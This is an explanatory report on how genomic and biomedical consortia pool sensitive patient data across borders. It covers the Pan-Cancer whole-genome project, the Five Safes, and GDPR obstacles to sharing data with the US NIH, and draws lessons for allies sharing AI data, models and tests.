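# Pooling sensitive data among allied democracies: lessons from genomic and biomedical consortia for sharing AI resources

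## What pooling sensitive data across borders involves

Data pooling means making data held by several organisations usable together, either by copying them to one place or by analysing them where they are. Geneticists have pooled data across borders since the 1990s. At a 1996 summit in Bermuda, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, agreed to publish every new stretch of sequence within 24 hours. Before that, scientists normally kept their data to themselves until publication (Rujano, Boiten and colleagues, 2024, *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences*).

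Open publication suited a reference sequence, but it does not suit the genomes and hospital records of individual patients. For those, the field adopted controlled access, which limits release to approved researchers working on an approved project under a signed agreement. The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), which opened in 2008, works this way and holds data from more than 6,300 studies. Allied democracies now face a related problem with artificial intelligence, because they and their companies hold data, models and tests that might be worth more if combined but could do harm if the wrong people obtained them.

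### Why one country is often too small

A rare disease, in the usual European definition, affects fewer than 5 people in 10,000. A rare cancer has fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, according to *An Evaluation of Rare Cancer Policies in Europe*. Many conditions are far rarer. A disease that affects one person in a million has about ten patients in a country of ten million, probably spread over several hospitals. Together, though, patients with rare conditions are numerous. *Genomic data sharing in Europe is stumbling* (Molnár-Gábor and Korbel, 2020) reports that 4% of European children have a rare disease. *A single centre experience of patients with rare cancers* reports that rare cancers, of which a European project counted 198 types, make up 20 to 24% of all cancers in Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom.

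A geneticist who finds an unusual variant in one patient often cannot tell whether it causes the illness without finding a second family with the same variant and similar symptoms. That family may live abroad. Molnár-Gábor and Korbel give the example of medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour. Researchers who combined genetic and clinical data from several countries found that the disease is frequently hereditary, and doctors received new recommendations for managing it.

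Solve-RD, a consortium for undiagnosed rare diseases, shows how pooling data can help diagnose patients. It spans 12 European countries and Canada, and had to overcome legal and logistical obstacles to sharing, according to Bio-IT World's *Pan-European Genomic Reanalysis Effort Yields Over 500 Diagnoses* (2025). It gathered data on more than 23,000 people, according to *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* (Wüstner, Ellwanger and colleagues, 2026). A systematic reanalysis of data from 6,004 previously undiagnosed families led to diagnoses for 506 of them, or 8.4%.

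Some of that gain came from newer software and longer lists of known disease genes, which a single hospital could have applied to its own files. The later results make a better case for pooling. Among 3,788 families with neurological or neuromuscular disease, the number with a diagnosis rose from 441 in early 2023 to 575 three years later. Of the 134 added, 21 had a defect in the gene *FGF14* that researchers had newly linked to late-onset ataxia, a loss of coordination. Once researchers knew about the defect, they could look for it in a large existing group of unsolved cases.

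### Copying, visiting and federated analysis

The traditional arrangement is to copy data to a central store. Each contributor replaces names with codes, converts its records to a shared format, signs a contract and sends a copy. The operator checks and merges the files, then handles requests from researchers. BBMRI-ERIC, a European network of biobanks (collections of tissue samples and linked data), runs such a store, which holds data on more than 10,500 patients with colorectal cancer. Under the contract, BBMRI-ERIC becomes the data controller, the body with legal authority over how and why the data is used, but the contributing biobanks can still veto any release.

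Full individual records cross the border here, often twice, first on the way into the store and again when a researcher downloads them. This arrangement makes merging and linking data easiest, which explains its long popularity. But after a download, the holder has little control over the data beyond a contract. Torrents, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cancer genomic data systems in precision oncology* that the holder can then hardly tell how securely the recipient keeps the data or whether they have been passed on. UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers, moved to a no-download system in 2024, but many research groups still have copies from before the change, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

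In data visiting, the holder keeps the records in its own secure computing environment, and researchers log in remotely to analyse them with software they bring in. The software crosses the border to the holder, and what researchers see on screen crosses back, along with any results the holder approves for release. The holder can log what each user does and withdraw access at any time. Genomics England, the state-owned company that holds more than 100,000 genomes from patients of England's health service, is a leading example.

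A researcher who visits data held in two places must build a separate analysis in each environment and then merge the outputs, so the records themselves are never combined. This limitation matters a great deal for international work, and Torrents and colleagues consider it more serious than the inconvenience or the cloud bills. One remedy is to copy the data to a single platform first and have researchers visit it there. The French Health Data Hub, for example, links national insurance, hospital and death records on one platform and gives each project a workspace there with no internet connection.

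Federated analysis leaves every record where it is and sends the computation to each site. The sites first convert their records to a common format. A coordinator then sends them all the same program, and each site runs it behind its own firewall and returns only summary results. Averages are easy to combine this way, but other statistics are harder. If site *k* returns the sum *S*ₖ of its measurements and the number *n*ₖ of its patients, the coordinator computes (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …), which is exactly the average that a merged table would give.

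The largest network of this type, OHDSI, has collaborators in 80 countries and covers the records of roughly 928 million patients. Each institution remains the controller of its own data and can decline a study. It cannot take back a summary after sending it, and summaries can reveal information about individuals. Federation also requires technical staff at every site and enough trust to run someone else's code where patient records are stored.

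Data can still cross borders in a project described as "federated". In the Federated EGA, national centres store their own files and publish only catalogue entries centrally. Poland, Norway and Sweden made the first datasets available in February 2024. But approved researchers may download the files, so for purposes of control the system shares copies of the data, even though the originals stay in their home countries.

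### One request from application to deletion

A university researcher who wants records from the colorectal cancer store submits an application giving their identity, institution and project to a three-member data access committee, which decides on requests. The data manager checks that the form is complete, a medical expert checks that the project fits the purpose of the collection, and an ethics check follows. The biobanks that supplied the records then have 14 days to object. France has a heavier procedure, in which a scientific and ethical committee assesses the project and the national data protection authority must authorise it.

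Data access committees vary widely in speed. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, surveyed 35 committee members around the world. About a third said that a review took less than a week, and 27% said four weeks or more. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete form. For 71% of the members, committee work was not in their job description. The sample is small, but the variation matters in practice because a researcher who needs four datasets may have to apply to four committees and wait for the slowest.

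After approval, the two institutions negotiate a data transfer agreement, a contract on what the recipient may do with the data and how it must store them. The negotiation can take longer than the committee's review. At the Netherlands Cancer Institute, a first reply takes four to six weeks and the whole process, including the contract, takes four to six months, according to *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers*.

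The researcher then receives a coded extract, by default with only the fields the project needs, and analyses it on the university's own computers. From then on, the data holder relies on the researcher to handle the data carefully. A secure environment adds an output check, an inspection of files before they leave. At Genomics England, where this step is called the "airlock", reviewers compare the files with the approved project and look for details that could identify a person. In a table, for instance, a very small count appears only as "<5".

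The last step is deletion. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) describes a project whose terms required every copy of the data to be destroyed at the end, including backups. The researchers had to load the file each morning and remove it each evening to keep it out of the overnight backup. Few data holders could check from another country that this had been done. Data visiting largely avoids the problem because the data stay with the holder, who can close the researchers' account when the project ends.

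### The Five Safes

Most of these precautions fit into the Five Safes framework, which originated in 2003 at the UK's Office for National Statistics as a description of its laboratory for confidential data. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) calls it the default for governing confidential data in several sectors and countries. It divides a decision about access into five questions.

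| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Genomics England refuses all requests from insurers |
| Safe people | Can the holder trust the researchers? | Genomics England vets each institution and excludes some countries |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent unauthorised use? | The French project workspace has no internet connection |
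| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Genomics England removes names, birth dates and health service numbers |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | The University of Dundee checks AI models, as well as tables, before they leave |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree. A data holder rates each dimension separately and then judges whether the combination is good enough, so strict settings can make up for very detailed data. At the other extreme, the holder of a table on a public website can't control who uses it or for what projects, so the data must be harmless.

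In the experience of Desai and colleagues, most breaches by academics are mistakes, and most of the rest come from researchers who find a rule inconvenient. They knew of no national statistics office that had ever prosecuted a researcher for misuse, and they recommend training and the threat of losing access rather than warnings about criminal penalties. This advice is sensible for academics who work with government statistics, but it helps much less against a thief or a foreign intelligence service, because neither has authorized access to lose.

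### Why a coded genome usually remains personal data

Pseudonymised data are records in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. Some data holders, including UK Biobank, call these data "de-identified". Someone normally keeps a key that links the codes to the people. Genomics England keeps one so that its staff can tell a patient's doctors if a researcher discovers the cause of the patient's illness.

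The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, treats information as personal if it concerns someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Coded records generally meet that definition if the key still exists. Destroying the key may not make a genome anonymous, because the sequence itself is distinctive. Molnár-Gábor and Korbel write that around ten single-letter variants are enough to trace a sample to one individual. Removing the variation would also remove the information researchers need. Patients with rare diseases are even easier to identify. Genomics England acknowledges that it cannot technically stop a doctor from recognising a patient with a rare condition, so it prohibits attempts to identify patients. The GDPR's stricter conditions for genetic data therefore apply to coded genomes too, as do its limits on sending personal data out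 of Europe.

Some genomic data falls outside the definition of personal data, but how much is disputed. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Regulatory issues* that genomic information is not always personal, since roughly 98% of the genome is non-coding DNA that may be hard to link to anyone in isolation. However, non-coding DNA also differs between people, and police laboratories use it for DNA profiles, which weakens this argument. Draft guidelines issued by European regulators in 2026 would let the same data be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means of identification that each is reasonably likely to use, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*. That test is harder to apply to genomic data because relatives share part of a person's sequence. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*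 that the EU's member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

### What allies might pool in AI

AI has no single equivalent of the patient record. Allies could share five rather different resources, and the harm from a leak differs with each:

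- Training data are the texts, images or records from which a model learns, and a leak exposes the people and the trade secrets in them.
- Computing power means access to the chips that train and run models, and an intruder could use it to steal other users' work or to run forbidden jobs.
- Model weights are the numbers a trained model consists of, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions.
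- Test sets are collections of evaluation questions, and once developers can train on the secret ones, a high score no longer proves ability.
- Test results record what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, and in the wrong hands they are a guide to misusing it.

Some of this damage can be repaired. Evaluators can write new questions, though this takes effort, and a developer can fix a weakness that a leaked report describes. Stolen weights are more like a stolen genome, because no one can recall the copies. The three arrangements also apply to AI resources to some extent. Torrents and colleagues mention that federated systems like those for cancer data could support training large language models.

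Three questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a cancer project and a shared AI test. The first is feasibility, meaning whether the partners managed to combine their data and learned something that none of them could have learned alone. The second is the legal burden, measured in months of delay, money spent and data that never arrived. The third is security and governance, including theft, misuse and disputes among the partners over who decides on access.

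## The Pan-Cancer project, which analysed genomes on three continents

The International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC) began in 2008, aiming to record the mutations in 25,000 tumours. It linked The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US programme, with research groups in 17 other countries and jurisdictions. Each project covered one type of cancer, or a few related ones, and aimed to study 500 patients, enough to detect genes mutated in at least 3% of cases. Campbell, Getz and colleagues (2017), in *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes*, put the funding at more than $900 million by then. Some countries' grants were the largest they had ever made for biomedical research.

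This division of labour left each group with data on only its own cancer. A group that had sequenced only liver tumours needed other groups' data to learn which features were unique to them. The consortium therefore set up the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes (PCAWG) to jointly analyse complete genomes that the groups had already sequenced. More than 1,300 scientists and clinicians from 37 countries took part, according to *Protecting data in the cloud*, an article from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL).

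### Starting again from the raw data

The groups could not simply merge their lists of mutations because they had used different software, which had also changed a good deal over the years. An apparent difference between two cancers might therefore have come from the software. Campbell and colleagues concluded that comparisons would mean little unless the partners repeated the core analysis with one set of tested programs.

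That meant going back to the raw data, which are bulky. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, here mostly about 100 letters long, and must read each position many times to be reliable. PCAWG required an average of at least 30 readings per position in the tumour and 25 in healthy tissue. Each patient supplied both samples, with the healthy one usually taken from blood. A mutation found only in the tumour is somatic, meaning it arose during the patient's life, while one found in both samples is usually inherited, or germline.

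The partners gathered data on 2,834 patients and dropped 176 after quality checks. That left 2,658 patients with 38 types of tumour, according to the main paper on the results, *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes* (Aaltonen, Abascal and colleagues, 2020). *Large-Scale Uniform Analysis of Cancer Whole Genomes in Multiple Computing Environments* (2017) puts the sequencing data at about 800 terabytes. Peter Campbell, one of the project's founders, told the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genome centre, that the hardware to store it all would have cost around $1 million.

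The project processed nearly 5,800 genomes, which took 10 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). That is about 1,700 core-hours per genome, and a single core would have needed more than 1,100 years to do all the work.

### The same software at 13 data centres

PCAWG spread the work over 13 data centres on three continents, using a mix of commercial clouds, academic clouds and traditional university computing clusters. A program may behave differently from one centre to another because it relies on other software installed there. The project's engineers avoided this by running the same containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, at every centre.

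The first program matched the DNA fragments to a reference human genome. Three separate sets of programs, called pipelines, then compared each patient's tumour with the healthy sample and listed the differences. One pipeline came from the Sanger Institute, one from the Broad Institute in the United States, and one from EMBL and the German Cancer Research Centre. The project then merged the lists.

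The project merged the methods' results for single-letter DNA changes by vote, counting a mutation if at least two methods had found it. To see why this helps, suppose that three methods each find 85% of the real mutations and that their misses are independent. The chance that at least two of them find a given real mutation is 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or about 94%. The vote also discards any false alarm that only one method raises. In practice, methods tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is not guaranteed.

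To test the method, the partners ran the three main pipelines and ten others on samples from 63 patients. For 50 of these patients, enough DNA was left to check the results by much deeper sequencing. Each main pipeline alone found 80 to 90% of the real single-letter mutations that any of the 13 had detected. The merged list contained 95% of them, and an estimated 95% of its entries were real, with an uncertainty range of 71 to 99%. Small insertions and deletions were harder to detect. A single pipeline found 40 to 50% of them, and merging raised the share only to 60%.

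Analysing every genome with the same software also repeats that software's mistakes across the whole dataset. In 35 patients with a group of blood cancers, the pipelines missed a well-known mutation in the gene *JAK2*. To remove common sequencing errors, the software ignored any change that also appeared in a reference panel of samples from healthy people. But 2 to 5% of healthy people have small groups of blood cells with cancer-related mutations, so the panel contained the mutation the software should have reported. The team caught the error because doctors already knew to expect the mutation in these patients. A similar error in an unknown gene would be much harder to notice.

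PCAWG's partners first gathered the raw data from many places into a smaller number of centres, then did the heaviest computing there. The Wellcome Sanger Institute describes this as moving the analysis instead of the data, which is accurate only for the computing done after the data had been gathered. The centres also sent back lists of each patient's mutations, whereas a federated network such as OHDSI returns only summaries. The project then placed copies of its dataset in several repositories, from which approved researchers can download the full records, including the raw data. PCAWG is therefore good evidence that partners can run identical software in many countries, but weak evidence that they can do so while keeping individual records where they were collected.

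### Failed jobs and missed deadlines

The partners closed the collection in autumn 2014 and published the main results in February 2020. Computing problems caused at least part of the delay. Seven Bridges, a cloud-analysis company that joined the project in October 2015, said the academic data centres could not meet the project's deadlines. The company was advertising its services, but the project's own engineers also describe serious trouble. Data from many laboratories varied in quality, which made jobs crash, and some jobs never finished. Each failure wasted time until somebody noticed it.

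Yakneen, Waszak and colleagues (2020) describe their system, Butler, in *Butler enables rapid cloud-based analysis of thousands of human genomes*. Butler collects measurements from every machine in a cloud, compares them with rules for normal operation, and automatically restarts a stuck job or a whole machine. It runs on several commercial and academic clouds, while rival systems of the time worked mainly on Amazon's.

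The team used Butler to identify 90 million inherited variants in 725 terabytes of data from all 2,834 patients. They report using 546,552 CPU hours in total, which seems to also include work on 232 pairs of samples from a separate prostate cancer consortium. This total can't be compared with the project's 10 million core-hours to measure efficiency, because the two cover different analyses.

To compare speeds, Yakneen and colleagues defined each pipeline's potential as the fastest pace at which it had processed 5% of the samples. Over the whole run, the pipelines under Butler averaged 70% of their potential, and the project's main pipelines averaged 49%. The main pipelines therefore took about twice as long as they ideally would have (1/0.49 ≈ 2.04), against 1.43 times for Butler, a difference of 43%. Both sets ran on the same infrastructure and samples, but the exact percentage is uncertain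 because they performed different analyses, each pipeline ran only once, and Butler's developers made the comparison themselves. The main pipelines' own record is more informative, and it suggests that crashes, repeated runs and idle machines roughly doubled the time they needed.

### What the pooled genomes revealed

PCAWG searched for driver mutations, the few somatic mutations that help a tumour grow. It found at least one in 91% of tumours, with an average of 4.6 per tumour. Because the data covered whole genomes, the researchers could also search outside the genes that code for proteins, which most earlier studies had not done. Only 785 (13%) of the 5,913 driver mutations affecting single points in the DNA were outside these genes, but a quarter of the tumours had at least one of them. About a third of the 785 affected a single switch that controls *TERT*, a gene that helps cancer cells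 keep dividing. The true number of *TERT* mutations is probably higher, because only about half of the tumours had enough readings at that spot for a reliable result.

Other findings depended on having many cancers in one dataset. Researchers already knew that inherited defects in the genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* leave a characteristic pattern of small duplications and deletions in breast and ovarian tumours. PCAWG found the same pattern in prostate and pancreatic tumours. It also linked rare inherited defects in *MBD4*, a DNA-repair gene, to a higher rate of one kind of mutation across cancers, and confirmed the link in data from 8,134 other samples. A project confined to one cancer would have had few carriers of the defect to study.

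Even this collection had too few samples of some cancers. In the 2017 version of the dataset, the researchers left twelve tumour types out of the analyses of individual types because each had fewer than 20 samples. Patients of European descent made up 77% of the total and those of East Asian descent 16%, which reflects where the contributing projects were. The mix of cancers also did not match their frequency in the population, because the partners had pooled the genomes they had.

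The project's immediate benefit was more to science than to patients. Solve-RD could count the families who received a diagnosis, but Aaltonen and colleagues still listed better treatment as future work. The project nevertheless succeeded as a test of feasibility.

### Why there was no single international cloud

The Pan-Cancer project's genomes were split among separate clouds, each holding the data permitted there. *Computing patient data in the cloud* (Molnár-Gábor, Lueck and colleagues, 2017) calls these "jurisdiction-based cloud silos" and attributes them to differences in national laws and in the consent that patients had given. Depending on the combination, a project could put its data on a given cloud freely, under conditions, or not at all. It would have been simpler for the partners to keep all the genomes in one cloud, buy computing power as they needed it and give every researcher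 an account.

The consortium used commercial clouds only for data with suitable consent. In the early stages, PCAWG processed data from about 1,000 patients partly on such clouds, quickly and at a relatively low price. In November 2015, Amazon's cloud service offered researchers a first set of 1,200 ICGC genomes, and the organisers expected the number to grow several-fold within a year, according to Medical Xpress' *ICGC brings more genomic health data to researchers* (2015). Other data had to stay in a particular country or region, or in an academic centre. For these, a project had to find a provider with a data centre in the right place and write the location into the contract. No standard method existed, so each project made its own arrangements.

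The partners also kept separate control over access to their data, even though they pooled the analysis. A researcher who wants the raw sequencing data for every PCAWG patient must apply to a US committee for the TCGA patients and to an ICGC office for the rest. Anyone can download the lists of single-letter somatic mutations for ICGC patients, but the same lists for TCGA patients require US authorisation.

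European institutions had further reasons for caution. As data controllers, they remain responsible for patient data even when a cloud company processes it. However, the company may not fully disclose its use of subcontractors, and a university research group can hardly inspect a global provider. If a patient withdraws consent, the institution may also have to erase the data, which is difficult because a public cloud may hold copies in several data centres. The GDPR reduces this problem by allowing researchers to keep the data if erasure would seriously impair the research.

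The silos resulted from laws that predated the GDPR and from consent forms, many of which patients had signed before anyone planned to combine the data. Campbell and colleagues had described the processed dataset by July 2017, ten months before the GDPR began to apply. Europe's older data protection law already restricted transfers to countries with weaker protection, and in October 2015, with the project under way, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The GDPR kept the restriction and added no special exemption for research.

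Molnár-Gábor and colleagues propose making the silos work together through a "hybrid" model, in which academic clouds under local law hold the data that could identify a patient and commercial clouds supply extra computing power for the rest. Common technical standards would let the same software run on all these clouds. The model needs little central planning, and each country can pay for its own part. They also argue that it offers some protection against foreign authorities, because a provider outside a country's jurisdiction need not obey that country's demands for data. This works only if no provider or subcontractor is under the foreign authority's jurisdiction, which is difficult to check when providers do not name their subcontractors.

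The available sources do not estimate how much delay or expense these legal divisions caused. The two applications, the separate cloud contracts and the engineering needed to make one system run on many clouds clearly added work or expense. But the largest piece of duplicated work, the reanalysis of every genome, was needed because the groups had never agreed on common software. They would have had to repeat the analysis even if the law had allowed a single cloud.

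### ICGC-ARGO and the proposed code of conduct

The consortium's next project, ICGC-ARGO, aims to link tumour genomes with records of patients' treatment and outcomes. Aaltonen and colleagues argue that reliable predictions for individual patients will require such data on tens of thousands of people, more than any one funder, company or health system could collect. PCAWG had asked for little clinical information beyond age, sex and diagnosis. Treatment records make the data more useful but also make patients easier to recognise. Molnár-Gábor and colleagues note that a diagnosis together with age and ethnicity is sometimes enough to recognise a patient.

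ICGC-ARGO also has to work under the GDPR, which was meant to give Europe one set of rules but lets member states add their own conditions for genetic and health data. Molnár-Gábor and Korbel describe how much these conditions differed by 2020. Dutch research institutions that used data only for research or statistics could set aside patients' rights to see or correct it. German rules required that nobody be able to draw direct conclusions about specific individuals. Countries also disagreed on whether patients could give "broad consent" to an area of research without knowing the exact study. A consortium working in several countries must find a legal basis that holds in all of them.

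In 2020, Phillips and colleagues called in *Nature* for an international code of conduct on sharing genomic data, and Molnár-Gábor and Korbel argued for using the GDPR's own procedure for such codes. Under this procedure, a body representing a group of data users drafts rules that spell out what the law requires in its field. A national regulator must approve the draft, and if the code covers several member states, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, gives its opinion first. An independent body then monitors those who sign up. A code can also serve as a basis for sending data outside Europe if the European Commission declares it valid throughout the EU and the foreign recipient makes binding commitments to follow it.

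A code for genomics could settle what counts as an adequate safeguard, so that a small laboratory would not need its own legal opinion for every project. But a code cannot override a stricter national law, add permissions to a consent form that a patient signed years ago, or remove a foreign recipient's duties under its own country's law. Molnár-Gábor and Korbel call codes "no panacea" and say that other measures may be necessary.

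Their case for a code is strongest where countries interpret the same vague phrase differently, because agreeing on an interpretation would help without changing the law. It is much weaker where the laws themselves conflict. On cloud governance more broadly, Rahimzadeh, Nelson and colleagues (2025) wrote five years later, in *Ethical governance for genomic data science in the cloud*, that questions remained about how to manage human genomic data there ethically and efficiently.

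## The block on sending European health data to the US National Institutes of Health

The Pan-Cancer partners coped with legal divisions by keeping patients' data on separate clouds. European institutions that wanted to share data with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) faced a harder problem when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. The NIH is the world's largest funder of biomedical research and runs its own laboratories and a research hospital. Because it is part of the US government, it cannot accept most of the terms on which the GDPR lets personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Several long-running collaborations stopped as a result.

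### The legal routes out of Europe

An institution may send personal data out of the EEA only on grounds that the GDPR lists. *International transfers of personal data for health research following Schrems II* (Hallinan, Bernier and colleagues, 2021) arranges these grounds in three tiers: adequacy decisions, then safeguards agreed with the recipient, then exceptions for specific situations. An exporter may use the exceptions only if neither of the first two is available.

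In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Data can then flow there freely, subject to any conditions in the decision. The procedure can take several years. By early 2021 the Commission had approved only twelve countries and territories, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland, according to *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), a joint report by the European academy networks ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM. Some approvals are partial. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, so it is of limited use to publicly funded researchers.

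Without an adequacy decision, the exporter and the recipient must agree on safeguards that give patients enforceable rights and a legal remedy. They usually use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved in advance and the parties may not amend.

The exceptions allow an institution to send data without either form of protection if, for example, the patient has explicitly consented to the transfer or the transfer is necessary for important reasons of public interest.

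### What a federal agency cannot sign

The EU has approved three successive arrangements for sending data to the United States, each covering only organisations that sign up to it. To join, an organisation must fall under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business conduct, or the Department of Transportation. The NIH cannot join because it falls under neither. In practice, most universities cannot join either, because the FTC has little authority over non-profit and public bodies.

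That leaves contracts and similar safeguards. Robert Eiss, a senior global health adviser at the NIH, described the agency's difficulties with these in a 2021 commentary for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genomic data. The GDPR's safeguards require the recipient to compensate the other party for certain losses, let patients seek redress in court, let a foreign body audit its computer systems, and submit to foreign courts. These terms conflict with US statutes and with sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Promising to cover another party's losses is a particular problem because US law generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not granted.

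The other safeguards looked more promising, since the GDPR's drafters designed some of them for public bodies. By 2021, none had solved the problem:

| Safeguard | How it works | Obstacle for the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contractual clauses | Both sides sign the Commission's fixed terms | US law forbids some of the terms, and nobody may change them |
| Bespoke contract | The parties write their own terms and a national regulator approves them | Regulators lacked guidance and had not set up a review process |
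| Binding agreement between public bodies | Two public bodies sign an enforceable agreement | European bodies were not pursuing such agreements |
| Non-binding administrative arrangement | Public bodies agree on terms that include enforceable rights for patients, and a regulator approves them | Patients' right to sue and US archiving laws |
| Code of conduct or certification | The recipient makes binding commitments to follow approved rules | Not feasible for a government body, according to Eiss |

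Private universities and companies could sign the standard clauses. The academies complain that this gave the private sector a large advantage, because companies could exploit publicly funded data that public researchers abroad could not obtain.

Data visiting keeps the records in Europe but may not avoid the problem. The academies treat remote access from abroad as a transfer, so an NIH scientist who logs in to a European server would face the same rules as one who downloads a file. Hallinan and colleagues note a contrary argument, based on an older judgment of the EU's highest court, that merely making data accessible may not amount to a transfer. But they warn that the legal concept of a transfer is vague and could change quickly. To be safe, an exporter would have to run the NIH's program locally and send back only anonymous results.

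### Why the exceptions do not suit a long study

Explicit consent works badly as an exception for existing collections, though it seems the most natural one for medical research. Participants must know the risks of a transfer to a country without equivalent protection. The European Data Protection Board takes this to mean that they can consent only to a specific transfer whose risks are clear in advance. Few older consent forms describe such a transfer or its risks, and researchers starting a study may not know where they will want to send the data ten years later. Asking participants for new consent is expensive. Some will have died, and a low response rate could bias the sample.

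The public-interest exception depends on an interest that EU or national law already recognises, and the threshold is probably high. The Danish regulator gave Ebola as an example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Board accepted that researchers could use this exception for an initial transfer, but not for repeated ones. A cohort study follows the same people for decades and regularly adds new measurements, so it needs the routine transfers that the Board does not want made under exceptions.

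### Two diabetes studies under the same law

The Statens Serum Institut, a Danish public health institute, supplied the NIH with data and biological samples from the Danish National Birth Cohort for a study of risk factors for type 2 diabetes. After the GDPR took effect, the institute said the samples could no longer legally be in the United States. It asked the NIH to return the data unless the agency joined the EU–US arrangement then in force or signed the standard clauses. The NIH could do neither and proposed negotiations that would include the Danish health ministry, but the institute demanded the samples back and refused to provide further data due under the original contract. As of April 2021, when the academies published their report, the research could not continue.

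Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare had worked with the NIH for 20 years to find genes that raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. The work also stopped, but in autumn 2020 the two institutions signed an agreement based on the public-interest exception and resumed it. The same regulation applied in Denmark and Finland, so the law alone does not explain the different outcomes. But Eiss wrote in October 2021 that the Finnish agreement was still the NIH's only data use agreement under the GDPR.

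Universities with NIH funding have had similar trouble. The NIH-funded project READISCA prepares for clinical trials in two rare inherited forms of ataxia. It has 20 sites in the United States and one each in France and Germany. Its investigators could not accept European contract terms on compensation, audits, foreign courts and the ownership of new data. They also wanted to use records from people who had joined earlier studies between 2009 and 2012. The parties eventually agreed to make their best efforts to inform existing participants about the transatlantic sharing, and to limit access to researchers on neurodegenerative disease. The negotiations delayed the work by almost two years. About five related studies had similar problems.

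These accounts come largely from the American side. The case studies in the academies' report are based mainly on an interview with a US neurologist, correspondence with Eiss and a few published articles. The Danish institute might describe the dispute differently.

### Working with summaries instead

Some groups continued their work by exchanging results instead of records. Researchers at University College Dublin split one study into European and non-European parts, analysed each separately and compared the results. European members of a consortium of more than 60 cohorts, led by the US National Cancer Institute, suggested either taking the same approach or doing all the analysis in Europe.

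In a typical version, each side estimates the effect of a gene or an exposure on its own patients, and a coordinator averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the estimates are *b*₁ and *b*₂ and their standard errors are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the combined estimate is (*b*₁/*s*₁² + *b*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²). For a common exposure in two large cohorts, this works almost as well as merging the records. It works much less well for a rare subtype of cancer, because a site with only three or four cases may be unable to produce a usable estimate. Researchers also have to choose their questions in advance, and each new question requires another round of work at every site. Eiss considers the results less scientifically valuable and the process more costly.

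Summaries don't help when the research needs physical material. Eiss reports that cancer doctors at the NIH's hospital could not obtain donor samples from a European bone marrow network for patients who were receiving experimental treatment and whose cancers had no other good options.

### Where the figures of 40 and 5,000 come from

The academies' report contains two figures for the total damage. According to one, the GDPR had stalled at least 40 NIH studies of cancer risk factors and exposures. The academies took this figure from *Confusion over Europe's data-protection law is stalling scientific progress* (Eiss, 2020), a comment in *Nature*. Eiss was the NIH's designated contact for researchers with GDPR problems, so he was well placed to know of such cases. But the academies do not list the studies or say how long each was held up, and "stalled" could mean anything from a late contract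 to an abandoned project. The figure is credible as a minimum, though Eiss also had an interest in changing the rules.

The other figure is a much weaker measure of damage. The report's summary estimates that the GDPR affected more than 5,000 collaborative projects in 2019, and Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* (2021) repeated that claim. But the main text says only that about 5,000 projects between the NIH and EEA countries were ongoing, most of them begun before the GDPR, and that the proportion involving shared data "is not known but it is probably high". Another passage attributes the 5,000 collaborations to the National Cancer Institute alone, which is one part of the NIH.

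This number comes from slides that Eiss presented at a Brussels seminar in November 2019. The NIH helped to organise the seminar, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The 5,000 projects are all those that could have been affected, including an unknown number that never needed to move personal data. Both figures come from the same official, so they do not confirm each other.

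### From Safe Harbor to the Data Privacy Framework

The Danish dispute began while an EU–US data-transfer arrangement was still in force, so the court cases that ended two such arrangements did not cause the NIH's problem. They did make every remaining route for sending data harder to use.

Since 2000 the European Commission has three times declared that US companies protect data adequately if they sign up to certain privacy rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the first two schemes, Safe Harbor in October 2015 and Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020, in cases brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy activist. The second judgment, known as *Schrems II*, concerned Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The court found that US intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk without adequate safeguards, and that Europeans had no proper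 judicial remedy.

The court left the standard contractual clauses in place but required exporters to check whether the recipient's country offers essentially equivalent protection and, if it does not, to add measures that make up the difference. Hallinan and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to every other safeguard, and to countries other than the United States. Hospitals that used to sign a standard form must now assess foreign surveillance law, though many lack the lawyers to do this, and they risk a large fine if they get the answer wrong.

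Coding the data can count as one of these extra measures, but the academies say the Board's guidance requires stronger pseudonymisation than the GDPR does. Genetic data may be unable to meet that standard.

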